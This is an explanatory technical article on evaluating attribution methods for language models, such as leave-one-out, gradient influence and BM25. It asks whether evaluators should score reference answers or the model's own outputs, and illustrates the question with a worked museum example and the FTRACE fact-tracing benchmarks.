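# Reference Answers or Model Outputs: Which Completion to Use When Evaluating Attribution in Language Models

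## What attribution methods trace and how they are tested

A language model takes a prompt and produces a completion, such as an answer, a summary or a translation. An attribution method scores how much each of a set of sources contributed to a given text from the model. A source can be a word in the prompt, a passage from a document in the prompt, or a training example. Users of a question-answering system may want to know whether an answer is based on the document they supplied or on something the model learned in training. Developers may want to find the training examples that contributed to a toxic reply.

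### How a model scores a completion

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a completion of $T$ tokens. The probability of the whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

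$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the first token of a two-token completion has probability 0.5 and the second 0.4, the completion has probability 0.2. Its log-probability, in natural logarithms, is −0.69 − 0.92 = −1.61. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative of this number, 1.61.

In free decoding, the model generates its own completion. The software picks a token from the model's distribution (for example, the most likely one or a random draw), appends it to the text and runs the model again. In forced decoding, the evaluator feeds the model a fixed completion and reads off the probability of each token, even if the model would have written something else. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) uses both terms for translation systems. Forced decoding is also called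 teacher forcing, a term from training, where the model predicts each word from the true preceding words instead of its own earlier predictions (*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, 2024).

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. Free decoding that always takes the most likely token produces "Sydney". Forced decoding on "Canberra" returns its probability, 0.3. Forced decoding can return a probability for any text, including text that the model would almost never write. Attribution methods also commonly use forced decoding on a freely decoded completion when they explain the model's own answer.

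### What can receive credit

Attribution to input words identifies which parts of the prompt made a completion more likely. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt that describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and has the model list his hobbies. The city scored +1.08 for "golfing", while the name Dave scored −0.45 for "cooking". In machine translation, the input words are those of the original sentence, and the aim is often to find which of them led to each translated word.

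Passages supplied to the model are larger units of the same prompt. A system that answers from documents puts several articles before the question, and the evaluator treats each article, paragraph or sentence as one source. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named the task of tracing an answer to these sources "context attribution".

Training examples, by contrast, affect the answer through earlier changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The examples are no longer present when the model answers. There are also vastly more of them. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a search for influential examples in a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens.

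### Ablation, gradients and text similarity

Separate research communities developed attribution to input words and attribution to training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two share most of their techniques, notably gradients and the removal of sources. Comparisons of methods for training data usually add text similarity as a baseline.

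Ablation means removing a source and measuring what changes. Removing one source at a time gives the leave-one-out score. For source $i$ in a prompt,

$$s_i = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without that source. If a completion has probability 0.4 with a passage in place and 0.1 without it, the passage scores about 1.39. A negative score means that the completion became likelier once the source was gone. With $n$ sources the calculation takes $n + 1$ runs of the model, a cost that Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, set out to reduce. For single words, evaluators often substitute instead of deleting, since a sentence with a hole in it may be unlike anything the model met in training; Miglani and colleagues swap Palm Coast for Seattle. For a training example, ablation means training the model again without it. Leave-one-out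 scores also miss redundancy: if two passages state the same fact, deleting either may change almost nothing, and both end up near zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, address this by averaging a source's effect over many subsets of the other sources, at much greater cost.

Gradient methods estimate the effect of a source without removing anything. A gradient is a list of rates: how fast some quantity changes as each of many numbers moves slightly. For an input word, the numbers are those of its embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the model, and the method measures how the probability of the completion responds to them. For a training example, the derivation starts from a single training step. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, ask how much one step on a training example $z$ lowers the loss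 on the case to explain. Here that case is a prompt with its completion, with loss $L(x, y; \theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The step moves the parameters $\theta$ by $-\eta \nabla_\theta L(z; \theta_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so to a first approximation

$$L(x, y; \theta_t) - L(x, y; \theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(x, y; \theta_t) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z; \theta_t)$$

The right-hand side is a dot product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. For gradients (2, 1) and (1, −1), the dot product is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.1, so training on $z$ made $y$ more likely. If the dot product is negative, training on $z$ made $y$ less likely.

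Garima and colleagues call their method TracIn. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.978. Following every step of a long training run is impractical, so the working version adds up dot products at a few saved snapshots of the model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this shortcut may reduce accuracy. Many later studies also divide each gradient by its length, because a few examples with very large gradients can otherwise dominate the ranking. Influence functions, an older, related method, add a correction for the curvature of the loss.

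The simplest text-similarity methods need no access to the model. BM25, a ranking formula from search engines, scores a document by the words it shares with a query. It gives more weight to rare words, adds less for each repeat of a word, and lowers the scores of long documents. When Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) used BM25 to look for the origin of a fact in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, they included the words of both the question and the answer in the query. For a question about Australia's capital, a sentence that names Canberra would then tend to outrank one about Australian beaches. Other similarity methods compare embeddings of whole texts and can match a paraphrase that shares few words with the query.

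### Two ways to test a method

Nobody can look up the true contribution of a source, so evaluators test methods indirectly. One approach compares a method's top-ranked sources with evidence labels, which are assigned in advance to sources that support the reference answer (the correct or human-written answer in the dataset). A source supports a statement if it states or entails that statement, whether or not the model used the source. Akyürek and colleagues trained a model on sentences already annotated with the facts they express, and labelled every sentence that expressed the fact in a given query. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) instead trained nine models on 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles, then asked questions whose answers appear only in those articles and in rewritten versions of them.

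The metrics for such comparisons come from information retrieval. For example, a method might rank ten passages, two of which are labelled as evidence, and place those two second and fourth.

- Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ sources that carry a label. In the top five here it is 2/5, or 0.4.
- Recall at $k$ is the share of all labelled sources that appear in the top $k$. The top three contain one of the two, so recall at 3 is 0.5.
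- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is one divided by the rank of the first labelled source, averaged over queries. This query contributes 1/2. If a second query has a labelled source in first place, it contributes 1, and the mean is 0.75.
- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers the whole ranking. As the cutoff moves down the list, recall rises and precision varies, and the metric is the area under the plot of precision against recall. A common estimate averages the precision at each labelled source: 1/2 at rank two and 2/4 at rank four give 0.5. A perfect ranking scores 1.

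Scores with the same name are not always comparable. Li and colleagues count a query as a success for recall if any valid source reaches the top $k$, so the 0.5 above would become 1. Akyürek and colleagues ranked only a selected pool of candidates for each query, to save computation. The pool held all the labelled sentences but only a few hundred distractors, so their MRR figures are upper bounds on what a search of the full training set would give.

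The other approach intervenes on the sources. A source influences a completion if removing or adding it would change the completion's probability, so the evaluator removes some sources and checks the result against the method's scores. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is how much $\log p(y \mid x)$ falls when the evaluator removes the $k$ highest-scoring sources. For example, if the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.05, the drop is about 2.08. A method that produces a larger drop with the same $k$ has picked more influential sources.

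The linear datamodeling score (LDS) checks more than the top of the list. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it for training data. The evaluator draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the sources and records the model's actual output $f(S_j)$ with only the sources in each subset present; $f$ may be the probability of the completion. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of its members, and the LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between outputs and predictions:

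$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} s_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

If a method gives sources A, B and C scores of 3, 1 and 0.5, its predictions for the subsets AB, AC and BC are the sums 4, 3.5 and 1.5. If the actual probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the method has the top two subsets in the wrong order, so its LDS is 0.5 instead of the 1 it would get for a correct order.

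Testing a subset of the passages in a prompt takes one more run of the model, while testing a subset of the training data requires training a new model. Park and colleagues put the number of models needed at 100 to 500, which Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider infeasible for larger language models. Their benchmark, *DATE-LM*, relies mainly on labels and practical tasks, using AUPRC to measure detection of toxic training examples and recall at 50 and MRR to measure fact tracing.

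The two approaches can rank the same methods in opposite orders. On the evidence labels of Akyürek and colleagues, Park and colleagues measured an MRR of 0.77 for BM25, 0.42 for their own gradient-based method, TRAK, and 0.09 for TracIn. They then removed training texts, retrained a small model and measured its accuracy on queries that it had originally answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 34% without the texts that TRAK ranked highest, by 10% without those that BM25 ranked highest, and by only 12% without the labelled evidence itself. Removing the labelled evidence may have had little effect because the model combined other facts to reach the answer, or followed a pattern in the wording. For example, a text that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" can help a model get from Korea to "Korean". Park and colleagues also mention errors in the labels, but doubt that these alone could explain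 such a wide gap. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* reports the same split for a model with 8 billion parameters, where BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact and a gradient-based method was better at finding examples that influence the prediction. Influence and factual support aligned more closely as models and training sets grew.

### The completion in the formulas

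The target is the completion $y$ whose probability or loss an attribution method explains. The leave-one-out score measures how the probability of $y$ changes when a source is removed, and the gradient dot product uses the loss $L(x, y; \theta)$. The evaluator must supply $y$, because neither formula determines it. The evaluator must also supply $y$ for the log-probability drop, and for the LDS when it tracks the probability of a completion. Even BM25 depends on $y$ when the query includes the words of an answer.

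Attribution software lets users choose which completion to explain. Captum, described by Miglani and colleagues, explains the model's most likely decoded text by default. If the user supplies a string, Captum instead explains the log-probability of that string, summed over its tokens. *Inseq*, the toolkit of Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), likewise either generates a text and attributes it, or forces the model to produce a text the user chooses and attributes that. Published tests also differ in which completion they use. Akyürek and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss on the true answer, whereas Li and colleagues give each method the response the model produced.

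An evaluator can test an attribution method on a reference target, which is the dataset's answer, or an output target, which is the text the model generated. The two are the same if the model's answer matches the dataset's word for word. But suppose the dataset's answer is "Canberra" and the model answers "Sydney". With the reference target, the method credits whatever makes "Canberra" more likely. With the output target, it credits whatever makes "Sydney" more likely, even though the evidence label is still on the passage about Canberra. Which target should the evaluator use, and how much does the choice change the method's score?

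## Two targets answer two different questions

With an output target, the evaluator asks what made the model give its answer. With a reference target, the evaluator asks what raises or lowers the probability of the correct answer. When the model is wrong, a source can strongly influence the model's answer but barely change the probability of the correct one, or the reverse.

### Reference, output and contrastive targets

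Let $y^{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the dataset's answer, and let $\hat{y}$ be the completion the model generated from the prompt $x$ with every source in place. Let $s_i(y)$ be the leave-one-out score of source $i$ with $y$ as the target. The reference-target score is $s_i(y^{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the output-target score is $s_i(\hat{y})$. The evaluator generates $\hat{y}$ once and holds it fixed. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.) likewise samples a response from the full prompt, then computes the probability of that same response on prompts with some sources removed. It can also score one sentence of the response, given the part that precedes it.

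A contrastive target is the difference between the model's scores for two completions. With the model's answer on one side and the correct answer on the other, it is $\log p(\hat{y} \mid x) - \log p(y^{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x)$, and the leave-one-out score of a source is

$$s_i(\hat{y}) - s_i(y^{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A source scores high if it favours the model's answer over the correct one. Yin and Neubig (2022) introduced scores of this form for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They call the completion that the target is contrasted with the foil. Given the words "Can you stop the dog from", the model GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attribution usually gives the most credit to the word just before the prediction, which explains little beyond the "-ing" ending. Contrastive attribution credits "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil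 is "walking". The evaluator therefore has to choose the foil as carefully as the target.

The foil can be a model output instead of a reference answer. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) contrast a translation system's output with and without the preceding sentences as context. In one example, the system translates "they" as the feminine "elles" with those sentences and as "ils" without them. The method then scores the preceding words by how much they favour "elles" over "ils". Sarti and colleagues avoid reference translations because human-written text differs from the text such systems produce.

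### The museum example

Suppose a user asks when a museum opened, and the correct answer is 1921. The prompt contains two passages. Passage A gives the correct year. Passage B gives 1912, but for another museum. The model's probabilities depend on which passages it sees:

| | Both passages | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "1912" | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Probability of "1921" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

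With both passages in the prompt, the model answers 1912. The leave-one-out scores, in natural logarithms, are:

| Target | Passage A | Passage B | Top passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (1921) | 0.92 | −1.10 | A |
| Output (1912) | −0.13 | 1.54 | B |
| Contrast (1912 minus 1921) | −1.05 | 2.64 | B |

The model, prompt and method are the same in every row, but the top passage changes with the target. Passage A ranks first for the reference target and raises the probability of 1921 from 0.10 to 0.25. Passage B ranks first for the output target, and without it the model would rarely have answered 1912. B's score is largest for the contrast target, because B makes 1912 more likely and 1921 less likely.

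If an evaluator ranked passages by the absolute value of their scores, B would come first under the reference target too, since −1.10 is larger in magnitude than 0.92. That ranking would correctly identify the passage that most affects the probability of 1921, but a reader could mistake B for evidence in favour of 1921 when its negative score means the opposite. Some gradient methods give only unsigned scores, which is one reason Yin and Neubig left them out when they asked people to predict a model's next word from its explanations.

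### Faithfulness and plausibility

Passage A is the right evidence for the question, but passage B drove the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that apply here. An attribution is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what drove the model, and plausible to the extent that it agrees with what people judge to be the right evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two. If a judge relies on a program that predicts reoffending, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it describes how the program reached its prediction.

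Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using human-provided gold labels to test faithfulness. Explanations have to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and gold labels reflect people's assumptions about what the model should have done. An annotator who has read only the question and the passages would mark passage A. A method that returned A as the explanation of "1912" would match that label but describe the model incorrectly.

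In experiments, plausibility and faithfulness can rank methods differently even when the target stays the same. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, compared gradient methods on models that predict a pronoun's gender. To test plausibility, they checked whether a noun of the matching gender got the highest score. To test faithfulness, they made substitutions that should not affect the decision, such as "woman" for "nun", and checked whether the scores stayed the same. On one model, SmoothGrad passed 98% of the plausibility tests and Integrated Gradients passed 88%. But Integrated Gradients did better on faithfulness, with average correlations of 0.74 to 0.80 between the scores before and after substitution, compared with 0.40 to 0.56 for SmoothGrad. Stability under substitution is only a proxy for faithfulness, since a method's scores could be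 stable but wrong.

The choice between output and reference targets is separate from the choice between faithfulness and plausibility. A reference-target score can be faithful, since passage A does make 1921 more likely. An evaluator can also judge output-target scores for plausibility, as Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues do when they compare the attributions of a system's own translations with cues that people marked.

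Support does not depend on the model at all. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that if a second model produced the same output, the same sources would support it, though different sources might have influenced it. An influential source may also support nothing the model wrote. In the museum example, neither passage supports the claim that this museum opened in 1912, so a search for supporting evidence should find nothing, while an influence score identifies passage B, which the model misapplied. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this kind of misreading as a reason to study influence, because users who can see the passage can correct the answer.

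### Where a reference answer can enter a test

An evaluator can use a reference answer in three parts of a test: the target the method scores, the target the metric scores, and the evidence labels. Published descriptions do not always distinguish these uses, and a test can use the model's answer in one part and the dataset's answer in another.

Suppose a method that explains the output ranks passage B first. Removing B gives the method a score of 1.54 if the metric is the drop in the log-probability of the output, but −1.10 if the metric is the drop in the log-probability of the reference, because 1921 becomes more likely without B. The method does what it was designed to do in both cases. Scoring against evidence labels would also penalize it, because the label here is on passage A.

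The table lists the main combinations. The last column gives the passage the method ranks first in the museum example, followed by the passage the test rewards.

| Target the method scores | What the test checks | Consistent? | Method / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Drop in the probability of the output | Yes | B / B |
| Reference | Drop in the probability of the reference | Yes | A / A |
| Contrast | Drop in the same contrast | Yes | B / B |
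| Reference | Evidence labels for the reference | Same answer, but the test compares influence with support | A / A |
| Output | Labels for what should have led to the output | Same answer, but the labels must change with the output | B / B |
| Output | Evidence labels for the reference | Only if the two answers match | B / A |
| Output | Drop in the probability of the reference, or in accuracy | Only if the two answers match | B / A |
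| Reference | Drop in the probability of the output | Only if the two answers match | A / B |

ContextCite's own evaluation falls in the top row because the method and both of its metrics use the generated response and no evidence labels. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) instead relies on human annotations of which sentences support the answer, and does not use ContextCite's ablation metrics.

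Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, deliberately mix the two targets. They apply attribution methods to the generated response but measure success by accuracy against the dataset's answer. They count a passage as important if it helps the model answer correctly, and consider a change in the response's likelihood too weak a criterion. Their metric combines the share of the documents' accuracy gain that the top-ranked passages recover on their own with the share lost when those passages are removed. For the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3, the attribution method TracLLM scored highest on this metric, with 0.66 for the top three passages against 0.38 for ContextCite. On the linear datamodeling score, which tracks the probability of the response, ContextCite scored higher than TracLLM on all three datasets, for example 0.90 against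 0.67 on TyDi QA.

The switch from the response to the correct answer may explain part of this reversal, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because the accuracy results come from a different dataset and accuracy is a coarser measure than probability. In the museum example, the accuracy metric goes wrong for a clear reason. If the model always gives its most likely answer, removing passage B turns a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy then rises, and the method loses credit for finding the passage that caused the error.

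Ding and Koehn avoid the mismatch by basing the labels on the model's prediction. Their models choose between a singular and a plural verb after a phrase such as "the consultant that loves the parents". An attribution method passes the test if a singular noun scores highest when the model chooses the singular verb, or if a plural noun scores highest when the model wrongly chooses the plural. On one set of such sentences, a Transformer chose the wrong verb form 41% of the time, and SmoothGrad passed the test on 92% of those errors. If the label had been fixed on the grammatically correct noun, all of those passes would have counted as failures.

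Even these labels rest on an intuition about what causes an error, which is why Ding and Koehn call this a plausibility test. The intuition can fail on correct predictions too. In one sentence, a model correctly chose the singular, but all three attribution methods gave the most credit to a singular noun that was not the subject. We can't determine from the label whether the methods were wrong or the model based its correct choice on the wrong noun.

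### The argument for output targets

The case for using the model's own answer can be set out in three premises:

1. An attribution explains an event, something that the model did.
2. The event is the output that the model gave.
3. A score for another completion explains something else.

If all three hold, anyone who wants to explain a model's answer has to use that answer as the target.

The premise that an attribution explains an event holds for explanations of answers, but it is too narrow as a definition of attribution, and a defender of reference targets can reject it. Forced decoding gives any completion a probability, and how that probability depends on the sources is a fact about the model. For example, Passage A raises the probability of 1921 from 0.10 to 0.25 whatever the model goes on to answer. A developer might want to know this, since it shows that the model makes some use of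 the right passage and that the error lies in how it weighs the two passages.

It is less clear how much such facts reveal about a model's behaviour. In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) had translation systems score correct translations against versions with an error the systems hardly ever make, such as replacing a noun with the German word for "thing". Small systems trained on the output of larger ones scored the faulty version higher in 5.3% of pairs built from human translations, but in only 1.3% of pairs built from machine translations. The test on human-written text therefore suggested a weakness that rarely shows up in what the systems write. Vamvas and Sennrich still recommend human-written pairs for testing how well a model handles text unlike its own. Their experiments compare completions and do not attribute them to sources,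 so they bear on reference targets only indirectly, but they give a reason not to read a reference-target score as a description of what the model tends to write.

**The event is the output that the model gave.** A single output may be an accident of sampling. In the museum example, the model answers 1921 a quarter of the time. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the random number behind each draw as an input separate from the model's distribution. The passages affect the distribution but not the random number, so attribution to passages can't fully explain why one draw gave 1912 and another gave 1921.

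An output-target score uses the draw only to decide which completion to examine, and then measures how the sources change that completion's probability. If the model happened to answer 1921, the output target would be 1921 and passage A would come first. Some evaluators, such as Trinh and colleagues, remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token.

The worry has more force when the evaluator wants to make a claim about the model in general. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that one sampled chain of reasoning is inadequate for causal claims, because the model defines a distribution over many possible chains. Their remedy is to resample: they regenerate the text from a given sentence onward, typically 100 times, and compare the resulting distributions of final decisions. The same idea carries over to sources in a prompt. Averaging the output-target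 score over all the answers the model might give, each weighted by its probability, yields

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, s_i(y) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If we group all answers other than 1912 and 1921 together, the average is 0.10 for passage A and 0.77 for passage B. Passage B therefore changes the model's answers far more, and this comparison doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to sample. The average is never negative, so it measures the size of a source's effect but not which answer the source favours.

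Evaluators can also regenerate the answer without a source and check whether its meaning changes. Worledge and colleagues propose this for training examples, as an alternative to measuring the loss on a fixed text. Suppose the model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A training example counts as contributing to that answer if a model trained without it answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if that model answers "3,475,000 metres".

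Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, apply a similar test to information in the prompt. They remove the information and draw four new answers to guard against chance. The information is influential if the model originally gave the answer it points to and gives that answer at most once in the four draws. It is non-influential if the answer appears three or four times, and unscored if it appears twice. Whether the answer is correct does not affect the result. With the probabilities in the museum example, passage B would count as influential about 89% of the time when the model answers 1912, and passage A about 95% of the time when it answers 1921.

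None of these remedies requires a reference answer. A reference is also a single completion, and often one that the model was unlikely to produce. Macar and colleagues found that inserting sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts into a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects, while inserting sentences that the model produced at that point had larger ones. Their experiment tested edits to reasoning, not the choice of target, but it gives no reason to replace an unrepresentative sample with text from outside the model.

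**An attribution score for one completion does not explain another.** Ding and colleagues support this with a thought experiment from translation. Two translations of a sentence agree up to some point and then continue with different words, each of which corresponds to a different word in the original. The attribution should therefore differ between the two translations. Attention weights, which measure how strongly a translation system draws on each input word, are the same for both, because the system computes them before it chooses the next word. Ding and colleagues conclude that a good method should adapt to whichever output the user specifies, whether or not the model considers it the most likely.

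This principle implies that the two targets are not interchangeable, but it gives no reason to prefer either. A method that adapts correctly will soundly explain both 1921 and 1912. The evaluator makes a mistake by applying the method to one and reporting the result as an explanation of the other.

The premise needs a qualification, because completions compete for probability. If 1912 and 1921 were the only possible answers, anything that made one more likely would make the other less likely, so ranking the passages by leave-one-out score for 1921 would exactly reverse the ranking for 1912. When answers are open-ended, though, a third passage that placed the museum's opening in the early twentieth century could make both years more likely at the expense of all the others. It would score well on both the reference target and the output target, and only the contrast would show whether it had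 helped move the model towards the wrong year.

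## Why evaluators fix the reference answer

The argument for output targets is about explaining a model's answers. People who test attribution methods also need evidence labels, comparable scores and a manageable amount of annotation, so they often use a reference target. Fact tracing, the search for the training examples that taught a model a fact, is a good case study.

### The FTRACE benchmarks

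Akyürek and colleagues built two benchmarks for fact tracing: FTRACE-TREX, with real facts, and FTRACE-SYNTH, with invented ones. The real facts come from TREx, a corpus of encyclopedia abstracts with annotations of the facts in each sentence. A fact has a subject, a relation and an object, for example "Mishal Husain", "works for" and "BBC". For each fact in a sentence, Akyürek and colleagues made two training examples, one with the subject blanked out and one with the object, and the model learns to fill in the blank. The full set has about 1.56 million examples.

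The queries come from LAMA, a test set that puts the same facts into template sentences. Each query's input is a sentence with a blank, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___". Its output field contains the correct entity, "BBC", rather than text the model generated, and the gradient methods compute their loss on that entity. Every TREx sentence annotated with the same fact counts as evidence, which gives an average of 83 labelled examples per query, including different blanked versions of the same sentence.

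Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model from Google, on these examples. mT5's original training data included Wikipedia, so the model could already produce many of the facts. To isolate the facts it learned from fine-tuning, they kept only queries where the correct answer ranked outside the model's top three before fine-tuning and first afterwards. They call this approach "novel fact injection".

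Facts that the model already knows leave little to trace. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.99 before fine-tuning, its loss is 0.01, so fine-tuning can lower the loss by at most 0.01. If the probability instead rises from 0.01 to 0.90, the loss falls by 4.50, and there is a real improvement to divide among the training examples. The gradient also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, derive

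$$\nabla_\theta \big[-\log p\big] = (1-p)\, \nabla_\theta \Big[-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\Big]$$

The bracket on the right is the negative log-odds of the answer. Its gradient does not shrink as the ordinary gradient does when the model becomes more confident in the answer. At $p = 0.99$, the factor $1-p$ makes the ordinary gradient one hundredth of the log-odds gradient. Akyürek and colleagues call this problem saturation.

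The filter doesn't fully solve this problem, because the model may still have been close to producing an answer that ranked outside its top three. FTRACE-SYNTH therefore uses 5,000 invented entities with names such as "entity-4", which can also appear as "IV-entity", and links them at random. The model answered none of these queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards.

### What the filter does to the choice of target

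On the filtered queries, the model's top answer is the dataset's answer, so the reference target and the output target are the same text. The reference target is harmless there, but the scores can't show how much the choice of target matters. Later studies treat correctness differently:

- Park and colleagues and Yu and colleagues reused FTRACE-TREX and kept a similar filter. In the newer study, 8,437 of the 31,479 queries passed.
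- Jiao and colleagues built a smaller version with 285 facts. Their account of how they selected the facts mentions no such filter.
- Yu and colleagues also created a benchmark of invented facts, CATT, with one-token reference answers. They check each model's overall accuracy, and they left one setting out of their main results because its models performed near chance.
- Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, train one model on a full corpus and another without the sentences that express a given fact. The first model must prefer the correct answer to every listed alternative, and the second must not. The lists have 5 to 60 candidates, so the first model might still write something else if left to answer freely.
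- Li and colleagues trace whatever the model answers and describe no check that the answer is right.

Without a filter on the model's own answer, the two targets can differ, and the evaluator needs a reason to prefer the reference.

### The evidence labels were made for the reference answer

If the model answers that Husain works for ITV, the labels on sentences about the BBC don't show where "ITV" came from. The evaluator would need new labels for every wrong answer, and the training data may not contain a sentence that states the error. When the evaluator uses the reference answer as the target, the method and the labels at least concern the same answer.

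However, even when the model's answer is correct, the labelled examples may not be the ones that taught it, as the retraining test of Park and colleagues suggested. In a newer version of that test, Yu and colleagues took 50 facts that a small mT5 model had learned in fine-tuning, removed 11,522 training examples chosen in various ways, and retrained the model. The labelled evidence for all 50 facts contains the same number of examples. The table includes EK-FAC, a form of influence function. The revised versions of TRAK and EK-FAC remove the $1-p$ weighting from the training examples' scores, and the revised EK-FAC also counts only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each example.

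| Examples removed | Labelled evidence removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Fall on other facts with the same relations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled evidence | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| TRAK's choices, as published | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK's choices, revised | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC's choices, as published | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC's choices, revised | 28% | 46 | 14 |

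Most of the examples that mattered to the retrained model were not labeled as evidence. Some of them apparently taught it what kind of answer a relation takes, since removing them also made the model worse at other facts with the same relation. A test on evidence labels therefore measures how well a method finds text that states the fact. This is a worthwhile task, but success at it is weak evidence that the method found what the model learned from.

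In the best-known comparison on FTRACE, Akyürek and colleagues (2022) reported an MRR of 0.78 for BM25 on FTRACE-TREX, against 0.62 for the best version of TracIn and 0.64 for the best embedding method. On the invented facts, where entity names varied, TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 0.88. In 2025, Jiao and colleagues still found BM25 well ahead on real facts, with an MRR of 0.80 against 0.32 for the best gradient method on a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

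Newer studies have largely replaced this single comparison with retraining tests and datasets that change one property at a time. In CATT, Yu and colleagues add distractors that copy the wording of the queries but concern other invented functions. BM25 recovered 96% of the labelled documents, and the revised scoring raised EK-FAC from 6% to nearly 100%. On a task with invented sorting rules, BM25 recovered all the labelled documents and the revised EK-FAC only 55%. BM25 remains useful for showing how well word overlap alone performs, but its lead in 2022 does not establish that gradient methods are worse at finding influential examples.

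### A fixed text gives every model the same test

Models word their answers differently, and some wordings can be much easier to trace than others. Li and colleagues tested a baseline that compares the text of a response with the text of each document, without using the model's internals. It placed a correct source in the top ten for 30.8% of responses from Qwen3-8B, but for only 4.3% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B. The questions and documents were the same, so the gap came from what the two models wrote, and using a reference answer would remove it.

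The argument is much weaker when an evaluator compares methods on a single model. The evaluator can generate each answer once, save it and give the same text to every method, so the saved output is as fixed as a reference answer.

Using the same reference answer for every model makes their scores only partly comparable. One model may give the reference a probability of 0.9 and another 0.001. The reference is then a typical output for the first model but one the second would almost never produce, so a difference in the method's score could reflect this gap as well as the quality of the attribution. An evaluator who wants comparable scores has to decide whether it is worse to test models on different wording or on text that some are much less likely to produce than others.

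### Nobody has to grade free text

A program can score thousands of rankings once it has a reference answer and labels. If the model writes its own answer, a person may have to decide what it means and which sources support it.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a rating scheme called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). Attribution here means that a source supports a statement. A statement passes if a typical reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, ..." with the statement filled in. Raters have to read the statement in context. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, the reply "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when that album came out. A source that gives his birth date and the album's release date supports it.

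Raters first see the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and judge whether they can understand the output. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at this point because raters might otherwise use it to fill gaps in an unclear answer. If the output is clear, the raters then see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the output. Five people rate each item, and the majority decides.

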